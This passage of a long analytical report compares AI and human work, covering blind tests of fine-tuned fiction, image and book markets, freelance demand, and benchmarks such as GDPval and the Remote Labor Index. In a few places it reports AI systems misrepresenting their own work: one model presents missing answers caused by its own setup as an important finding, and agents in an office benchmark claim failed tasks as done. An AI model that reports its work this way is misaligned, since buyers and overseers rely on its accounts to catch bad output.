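| General, better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, closer in style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the AI was given ordinary prompts, trained readers chose the human passage nearly three times in four. General readers had no clear preference on style, but judged the AI's passage better written somewhat more than half the time. Similarly, in a blind New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's text.

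The general readers, however, hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on writing quality, while the trained readers scored 0.41. The lean towards AI is unlikely to be luck, since it comes from 2,850 judgements, but it is an average over people who agreed so little about which passages were better. Some may have had firm but different tastes, and others may have been close to guessing. Either way, the result does not show that the public has a settled liking for AI prose.

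### A model trained on one author's books

Fine-tuning means giving an already trained model further training on chosen material. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They kept the test passages out of the training and checked that the results overlapped little with the originals.

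Trained readers now chose the AI's passage 58 percent of the time for quality and 74 percent for style, and general readers favoured it by a wider margin. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers chose the AI's passage for quality more than half the time. Authors with more published work were no easier to imitate.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would have earned about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to steer and edit into a novel. The study tested 450-word passages, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles plot or character over 300 pages.

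The task also favoured the model, which had been trained on every book the novelist had published, while the human writer had read only 20 samples. The model imitated these novelists better than talented graduate students did, but the study didn't test whether it wrote better than the novelists, because the researchers kept the original passages out of the quality contest in case readers recognised them.

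*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reported a version of the comparison in which two panels decided each pair by majority vote. One had three trained judges, and the other had five general judges from a pool of 131. With ordinary prompting, the trained panels preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs and the general panels in 44.0 percent, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points.

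This is weaker confirmation than it seems. The 28 trained judges were the same people, and their agreement scores match those in the first paper, so the two papers probably share the expert judgements. Majority voting also exaggerates a preference. If each member of a panel favours human prose three times in four, the panel will usually favour it more often than that. The 6.7-point gap is a difference of six pairs out of 90. The first paper, which had far more lay judgements, found that the two groups moved much closer together, but general readers still favoured the fine-tuned AI on quality by a margin 12 points wider than the experts' margin, which is too much to put down to chance.

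### Real faults or telltale habits

The judges also had to explain their choices. General readers tended to praise a passage because it flowed, was well organised or easier to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", though Wallace was famous for very long sentences. Trained readers wrote longer explanations and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view and the imagery, and marked down prose that explained too much. Two of them independently faulted the same imitation of the French writer Annie Ernaux for spelling out how uncomfortable the characters felt among the wealthy, which the scene already showed.

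Trained readers may have noticed real faults like this one, which weaken the writing for any reader. Or they may have learned to recognise and dislike chatbots' habits, in which case their objection should disappear once somebody trains those habits away.

The effect of fine-tuning favours the second explanation. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The prompted passages it rated most AI-like also did worst with trained readers. There is also evidence that the habits come from a particular part of a model's training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed one family of open models through successive stages of training and found that the later stages, which teach a model to give the kind of answers people want, made its stories more predictable. A model that writes blandly may therefore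 be able to write differently, much as the uneven letter spacing that annoyed typesetters in the 1980s came from the software and not the printer.

The trained readers did not know which passages came from a machine. They agreed with one another far more than general readers did, and they changed their verdict when the text changed, as good judges should. Clichés and needless explanation are also faults in anybody's prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices, and three measured features together for about 25 percent, so most of what the readers were reacting to remains unidentified.

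The experts probably identified real faults that fine-tuning could correct. But people who use an ordinary chatbot do not get the fine-tuned model, so the experts' complaints still describe much of what they receive.

The trained readers were not entirely sure of their own standard either. A few weeks after the test, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of them which passages the AI had written. One said they had looked "primarily for just readability", much as the general readers had. Another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the effect of American writing programmes. The trained readers may have agreed with one another partly because they had attended similar programmes and read the same books.

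### Pictures that people took for human work

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and asked its readers to tell which were which. The organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious defects such as malformed hands. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median person got 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

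Of the 9,152 respondents who named a favourite picture and had judged whether a human or an AI made it, 56 percent chose an AI picture, slightly more than the AI share of the set. Overall, 77 percent thought a human had made their favourite, while other respondents thought so of the same pictures 55 percent of the time. When the favourite was an AI picture, 68 percent of those who chose it thought a human had made it, compared with 46 percent of other respondents.

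People who disliked AI art were only a little less likely to choose it. Among those with the lowest opinion of it, 47 percent still picked an AI picture as their favourite, and four in five of them believed a person had made it.

Expertise helped modestly. The 379 respondents who described art as their job or greatest passion, and considered themselves experts, sorted 67 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 59 percent for people with no knowledge of art. They were just as likely as others to think a human had made their favourite picture. These scores measure how well experts spot AI pictures, not how good they think the pictures are, so the test is not the visual equivalent of the prose experiment. The respondents were also readers of a single blog, and the organiser chose pictures that were hard to sort.

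It is unclear whether liking a picture led respondents to believe that a person made it or the reverse. They named their favourite after sorting the pictures, so some may have chosen from those they already thought were human. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. These readers also tended to think that a person had written the poems they liked, even though they gave the AI's poems an average of 5.3 out of 7 and those of poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson 4.2.

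Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people's accuracy in detecting AI output was generally around chance, though AI voices were easier to identify than pictures or text. Some very small groups of specialists did much better. Two poetry critics both picked out an AI poem, and two assessors of applications to a physiotherapy course identified the AI-written statements 97 and 99 percent of the time.

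### What a label changes

Most buyers of a story or a picture know, or think they know, who made it, and that belief affects what they say about it. In the poetry experiment, two further groups read the same ten poems with labels. Those who believed named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who believed an AI program had. Part of that difference may be respect for famous names, since the human label always included one.

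In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgements of literary style and found a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards work credited to a human. Judges praised or criticised the same features depending on who they thought had written them. AI judges showed a bias of 34.3 points, which should worry any company that uses them to rank creative work with the author's name attached.

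Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words, labelled as human, labelled as AI, or with no label. The labels had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable people found the story, but with roughly 85 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Haverals found. People who thought more effort had gone into the story enjoyed it more, including those who believed an AI had written it.

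These results make it harder to predict sales from the blind tests. A general reader who prefers an AI passage in a blind test might like it less when it is labeled as AI, or might not care. That depends on what the reader wants the passage for, and markets provide some evidence on this.

### Freelance writing after ChatGPT

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of a large online platform in which demand for freelance writing fell by 30 percent after ChatGPT's release, relative to work that software cannot easily do. Demand for software and web development fell by 21 percent. A second study in the review found that individual freelancers in exposed writing jobs got only 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. The results may differ partly because the first study counted the jobs clients advertised, while the second followed people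 who were still finding work.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Upwork's postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as its postings overall in the two years after early 2023. Content writing's share of postings kept falling, from about 1.8 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.3 percent a year later. It accounted for 14 percent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

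Chin and colleagues stress that AI is not simply replacing freelancers. Video and animation, which people seldom attempt in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace, and 20 of the 63 kinds of work they compared did not fit the pattern that heavy ChatGPT use goes with a shrinking share. Both companies gain if the public believes that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers. The figures on writing are easier to believe because they run against that interest.

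A client who now drafts product descriptions with a chatbot has in effect decided that the drafts are good enough. That is consistent with the judgments of general readers in the blind tests, but it doesn't prove that clients like AI prose. A draft that arrives in seconds and costs almost nothing would attract them even if they thought it slightly worse than a person's.

Skill seems to have given freelancers little protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers lost contracts and earnings as other freelancers did, and perhaps more. If clients had been replacing only poor writers with chatbots, the best writers should have done better. Performance oversupply, in which a product is better than its buyers need, would explain their losses. The best freelancers may also have charged more, which gave their clients more to save.

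Illustrators have lost work too. A study summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) found that image generators cut postings for image creation by about 17 percent. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional artists, most of whom strongly opposed using AI. The artists reported pressure from clients and bosses to use it, and fewer opportunities. As with the Society of Authors' survey of translators, people who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

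### Image marketplaces

Stock images offer a cleaner test of taste than freelance writing because price doesn't affect which image a customer picks. On one of the largest platforms, customers pay a subscription and every image costs the same. In December 2022 the platform began to accept AI images, which sellers had to label, but it excluded them from some categories, such as pictures containing a brand name. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared outcomes in the categories that admitted AI images with outcomes in those that did not.

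Buyers knowingly chose the AI images. According to the study's latest abstract, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), total sales rose by 82 percent, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent and the number of active artists who worked without AI fell by 29 percent. The 2025 version put the rise in total sales at 39 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers also found that image quality rose by 10 percent, but they measured quality by predicted sales, which reflect buyers' standards, and no photographer judged the pictures.

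The labels evidently did not put these buyers off. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the buyers are mostly writers and businesses who need a picture for an article or a pamphlet. They probably care less about the artist than someone buying a painting for a wall does.

Customers for 3D models, by contrast, bought few that were made with AI. CGTrader, a marketplace that supplies game designers, architects and film-makers, began accepting AI-generated models about a year before it published its figures. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, reports that these made up one in six uploads but only 2.6 percent of sales and one dollar in every 90 of revenue. One customer in five had tried an AI-generated model and found it inadequate, four times as many as had tried one and found that it worked well. Customers build their own products on top of a 3D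 model, so a defect that would pass unnoticed in a picture can make the model useless to them. The customers are professionals, so lay and expert standards hardly differ here.

Comic artists have also fared better than other illustrators. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after the launch of a popular image generator. Illustrators who did not adopt AI posted less and received fewer bookmarks from viewers. The economists attribute the smaller effect on comic artists to the need to keep a style consistent from one panel to the next. An image generator can therefore be good enough for a single picture but not for a comic.

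### Novels on Amazon

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched each novel with its daily sales on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20 percent of titles and 12 percent of sales, but only 10 percent of the best-selling 5 percent of titles.

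The average AI book therefore sold worse than the average human one, as the trained readers would have predicted. But the AI books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026, and one of them took in $643,000. The true share may be higher, because Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages in the 2025 experiment, and a newer version may also miss some.

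Books without detected AI text also earned less. Their revenue per book in the first 90 days after publication fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where revenue for these books rose by 35 percent. This pattern suggests that AI books were taking sales from the others, but genres go in and out of fashion for many reasons, and eight genres are too few to be sure.

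### When each choice is reasonable and the market grows more alike

In a blind test, a reader compares one AI passage with one human passage, so the result can't show whether the AI's next hundred passages will resemble the first. Suppose 100 cafés each need a picture for the menu, and 90 owners choose the same warm, softly lit style from an image generator because they prefer it to a local illustrator's sketch. Every picture is good enough for its owner's purpose, and nobody has chosen badly. But customers now see similar menus at most of the cafés, and an owner who hoped to stand out doesn't, a loss that the price of the picture didn't reflect.

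There are signs of sameness in the image markets. Goldberg and Lam's latest results show AI images clustered in a narrow range of visual characteristics. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) describes photographers who suddenly found Adobe Stock rejecting their work in bulk, most often because the agency already had similar content.

Researchers in the Amazon study looked for rare phrases, meaning strings of five or more words that appear in at most five other books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books and 38 percent in the 50 top-earning books without detected AI text. Among the best-selling AI books, those that earned more also reused more of these phrases. The measure cannot show that any book copied another, but readers evidently did not avoid books with familiar phrasing.

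Some fiction was already formulaic before AI, however. The figure for prize-winning and prize-nominated novels was only 19 percent, so the human bestsellers were closer to the AI books than to the literary ones. Readers of genre fiction often want familiar stories, so a wider choice of them at low prices may suit these readers well.

A narrow range of AI work does not necessarily make the whole market narrower. In the 2025 version of their paper, Goldberg and Lam found that the variety of images on offer rose by 28 to 35 percent because so many more people were making them. Stock photographers also shifted into niches, and the Pixiv illustrators most exposed to AI avoided the tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of series.

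Whether that variety lasts depends on how many of those artists can still earn a living. The fine-tuned models in the prose experiment were cheap because 30 novelists had already written the books used to train them. A reader who is happy with an $81 imitation has no reason to consider the next novelist worth imitating, and falling revenue per book gives that novelist less reason to start writing.

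## AI on paid professional work

Unlike readers in a blind test, a client who commissions a floor plan or a sales quote has to use the result, so tests of AI on paid work look at whether it finished the job. By November 2026 these tests had produced very different scores. The best model matched or beat professionals on about three-quarters of the office tasks in one test, and completed 41 percent of the freelance projects in another. No model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The scores differ mostly because the tests cover different work and apply different standards. Whether a buyer gains from using AI also depends on what it costs to find out that the work is bad.

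### Blind comparisons with professionals

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a formatted manual for handling reservations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

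Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the professional's work and the AI's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first results, in autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of the time. When Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) presented the test at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the top model had reached about 74 percent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) lists a matching score for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

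The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so a model's score depends partly on who judges it.

Much of the AI's work was usable even when it lost a comparison. Other experts rated the work on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, and their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29 percent of the ratings, they judged the work bad or catastrophic, and in 23 percent they preferred the AI's version. GPT-5 had won 39 percent of its comparisons. If about 71 percent of the rest was usable, then roughly four-fifths of all its work was usable. The headline score measures how often AI beats or equals an expert, so a buyer with modest requirements could accept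 far more of the AI's work than that score.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought examples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took an average of 29 hours and cost $143,991 altogether, or about $600 each. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another was to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for a particular list of instruments.

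Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the AI passes.

| Published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
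| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent, but the Center has since put it at 15.8 percent.

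In 2025 much of the AI work was unusable. AI agents, which carry out a job in many steps, submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. About 36 percent of the work was incomplete and 46 percent was of poor quality. By July 2026 the faults were smaller. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. The Center thought Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because its prongs were crudely rounded.

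Better equipment accounts for some of the rise. In the original tests, agents had a budget of $30 a project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and one hour, according to Brand and Burnham. By July they had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft. The Center raised the budget to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software than the first models and still passed less than 4 percent of projects, so most of the later gains probably came from better models.

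Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed on 94.4 percent of judgements, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly all the AI work in the first round was bad. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The researchers checked every success again, however, which guards against scores that are too high.

The pass mark is also stricter than many buyers would be. The scoring scale has no grade for work that is worse than the freelancer's but that a client would gladly accept at a quarter of the price. The newsletter editor in the earlier invented example made that choice by buying 300-dot printing. The index therefore measures how often AI can match the quality of the professional's work, and probably understates how often a client would choose AI.

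### An employer's standard and a maintainer's

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) later tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They scored the models against a checklist of what Epoch expects from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

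Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, at 65 percent. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

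This result depends partly on how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task that AI learns to do, no model will meet the standard on the tasks that remain, however much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a similar standard to software. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge them. Code that runs correctly can still fail, for example because it is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and Fable 5.1 32.4 percent. Maintainers are specialists,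 but they are also in the buyer's position because they will have to keep the code working for years. The expert's standard and the buyer's standard are therefore nearly the same, as they were for the game designers and architects who bought few AI-made 3D models.

### Why the scores differ

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks, about 7 hours each | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | About 74% |
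| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours each | The work equals the freelancer's and a client would accept it | 41.3% |
| Epoch's tasks | Epoch's own research and design work | The work meets everything on the employee rubric | No model |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | The maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% |

GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent on GDPval when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent, so the timing of the tests cannot explain the gap. Brand and Burnham suggest that the kind of work does. GDPval's tasks mostly end in text, spreadsheets or slides, which AI models handle well. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it leans towards animation, 3D design and music, where models have been weaker. An agent that has to make a 3D model must also operate design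 software.

The length of the jobs seems to matter less. GPT-5 and its rivals did best on GDPval's shortest tasks and worse on longer ones, but the Center found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the human time rose. AI still fails at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recording, but takes only a few minutes to do some that take a person hours.

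The tests also differ in how much context they give the AI. GDPval prompts contain everything needed, although working out what is needed is often a large part of a real job. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their length. Freelance briefs are closer to being self-contained, as Brand and Burnham note. Epoch's tasks require the AI to find the context, as an employee would, and the models did worse on the open-ended ones.

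A model that gets most things right can still fail a test that requires everything to be right. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and the AI meets each of them 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would average 90 percent on a rubric but complete the whole job only 35 percent of the time. If it met each requirement about 93 percent of the time, it would complete the job half the time. This is one reason a score can stay low for years and then climb quickly, as the Remote Labor Index did in 2026.

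### An AI judge that passed too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety and its partner tried to automate it. They built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted its strictness on four earlier models until it accepted about the same share of their work as the human evaluators had, roughly 3 percent. Then they tried it on two newer models.

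| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated success nearly threefold for GPT-5.5 and more than twofold for Opus 4.8. Human evaluators had rejected at least about 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 work and 56 percent of the Opus 4.8 work that a buyer relying on the judge would have accepted. These are minimums because they assume the judge passed everything the evaluators passed.

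The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to find this out, so a judge that cannot reliably operate the software sees only the attractive picture. The adjustment on earlier models probably made matters worse, since their bad work was easier to recognise.

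The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers can use it to tell whether a new model is better than an old one. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has a milder version of the same weakness. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

### When an AI attempt pays

Suppose a buyer has a job for which a freelancer would charge $600, about the average for the Remote Labor Index. An AI attempt costs $150, which was the Center's spending limit for Fable 5, and checking the result costs $60. If the work is bad, the buyer hires the freelancer after all. With a success rate of p, the expected cost is:

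expected cost = 150 + 60 + (1 − p) × 600

The buyer spends $210 whether or not the AI succeeds, and avoids the $600 fee only if it does. The attempt saves money on average if the success rate is above 35 percent ($210 ÷ $600).

| Success rate | Attempt and check | Expected freelancer's fee | Expected total | Compared with $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $210 | $505 | $715 | $115 more |
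| 35% | $210 | $390 | $600 | The same |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $210 | $352 | $562 | $38 less |

A buyer who tried the best AI first on every such job would therefore have lost money in July but saved about 6 percent in November.

That average hides large differences between the index's projects, half of which cost $200 or less. For a $200 job, trying AI and checking its work costs more than hiring the freelancer, so AI would lose money even if it always succeeded. At a 41.3 percent success rate, a job has to be worth more than about $508 for the attempt to save money. For a $2,000 job, a success rate of 10.5 percent is enough to break even.

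This assumes that AI succeeds as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the money, so its successes were mostly cheap jobs. But those were only about six projects, and the Center later found that long jobs were no harder for AI than short ones, which is evidence for the assumption.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula for GDPval, where the average task cost $361 for a professional to do and $86 to review. The AI cost less than a dollar, so almost the whole cost of using it was the expert's review time. At GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, trying it first cut the expected cost by 15 percent, to about $307. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of the time, and trying it first cost more than having the professional do everything.

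A buyer can also ask the AI to try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a second one would be worth buying whenever the first was. But the jobs that AI failed the first time are probably harder, which lowers the odds, while the buyer's complaints may raise them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course. The first website was accurate but "joyless", and the next attempt was a childish game that involved ringing bells. The AI fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but he had to find them all himself. Retries like these use little computing but much of the buyer's attention.

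### If the checker misses bad work

The formula's most important assumption is that the checker spots all the bad work. If Fable 5.2 succeeds 41.3 percent of the time and the checker lets through one bad piece of work in ten, the buyer's expected spending falls from $562 to $527, because nobody hires a freelancer to redo work that seems fine. Worse checking therefore makes AI look cheaper in the accounts, but about 6 percent of the jobs contain a fault the buyer has not noticed. If each of these faults eventually costs more than about $1,240, roughly twice the freelancer's fee, the buyer would have done better to hire the freelancer from the start. Where the work is a credence good, the buyer may never connect the loss to its cause, much as clinics seldom heard about the tumours their software had missed.

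The mistakes may also be expensive. About 3 percent of GPT-5's failures on GDPval were catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. These failures occurred in less than 2 percent of all its tasks, but Patwardhan and colleagues left their cost out of the savings estimate.

Sixty dollars may not be enough to pay for a good check. At the rates in GDPval's figures, it buys about 76 minutes of a professional's time, but GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes on average. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index took only 11 minutes, but they could compare the AI's work with a freelancer's finished work. A buyer who has commissioned only the AI has nothing to compare its work with, and may not know what a good ring setting or floor plan looks like.

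An AI's own account of its work is a poor substitute for checking it. The software company Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which AI agents carry out office procedures across several applications. In one analysis of failed tasks, Anthropic's Opus had wrongly reported the task as done in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 84 percent and Google's Gemini in 91 percent. Newer models may report failures more accurately, but a buyer who checked only the jobs these agents reported as failures would have missed most of the bad ones.

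### Work that a colleague has to fix

Inside an organisation, the person who saves time with AI is often not the one who has to check the result. In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp Labs, which belongs to a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* about "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so a colleague has to interpret, correct or redo it. In their survey of American employees, a large minority said they had received some in the previous month, and recipients often thought less of the colleague who sent it.

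When an employee passes on flawed AI work, the firm can lose time even though the sender saves it. Suppose an analyst who would need three hours to write a report gets one from a chatbot in 15 minutes and sends it to two colleagues. Each colleague spends an hour and a half working out which figures are wrong. The analyst has saved two and three-quarter hours, but the colleagues have lost three. A survey that asked only the analyst would still show a large gain in productivity.

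The survey of recipients has the opposite weakness, because people notice AI's part in a colleague's work mainly when the work is bad, and may take good AI-assisted work for the colleague's own. They may also blame AI for carelessness that would have happened anyway. The survey is reasonable evidence that the problem is common, but it can't show whether organisations lose more time to AI than they save.

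Managers could reduce the problem by making whoever sends AI output responsible for checking it. Using AI would then be worthwhile only when checking takes less time than doing the work. A buyer who pays for both the output and the checking already has to make this comparison.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking a proof can take people almost no work. AI systems have now solved famous open problems, and when an AI writes its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, mathematicians can know the proof is right without trusting the AI. This matters most when a proof is long, because a person reading a million lines at one line a second, without a break, would need more than 11 days.

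A reliable automatic check can make AI useful to a buyer even when it rarely succeeds. Suppose an AI proves a given theorem in only one attempt in 100. Over 100 independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the computer discards the failures without anybody reading them. If a person had to check each attempt for $60, the checking alone would cost $6,000. AI can therefore be very useful in mathematics at a success rate far too low for a client who wants an advertisement, which a person has to judge.

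People still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they care about, but they can do that by carefully reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the whole proof. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a result is true, and few would learn much from a million lines of code.

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs. A computer can test whether a file opens, whether a video is eight minutes long or whether a spreadsheet's totals add up. It can't yet reliably tell whether a client would be pleased with a ring design. Automated tests catch many errors in software, but a maintainer has to decide whether the code is worth keeping.

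### Falling prices

AI attempts are getting cheaper much faster than people's time. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year.

If the price of a Fable 5 attempt fell 13-fold, from $150 to about $12, an attempt and a $60 check would cost $72. The success rate needed to break even on a $600 job would drop from 35 percent to 12 percent, so even Fable 5, with its 15.8 percent success rate, would be profitable. A $200 job would require 36 percent, which Fable 5.2 has already passed. Checking would account for more than four-fifths of the $72, so further cuts in the price of AI would make little difference. But Epoch's estimate comes from standard tests, and the price of long projects that need professional software may fall more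 slowly.

The price of the best model has not fallen as much. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it writes, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1. The Center's budget for each freelance project rose from $30 to $150 in nine months as it moved to stronger models. Buyers who stay at the same quality get the 13-fold price drop, while those who always want the best model may pay more each year.

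AI models can themselves be better than a buyer needs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and they left industries such as government and real estate out of their test for that reason. Anthropic similarly recommends that customers start with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, although that model completes only about half as many Remote Labor Index projects as Fable 5.2.
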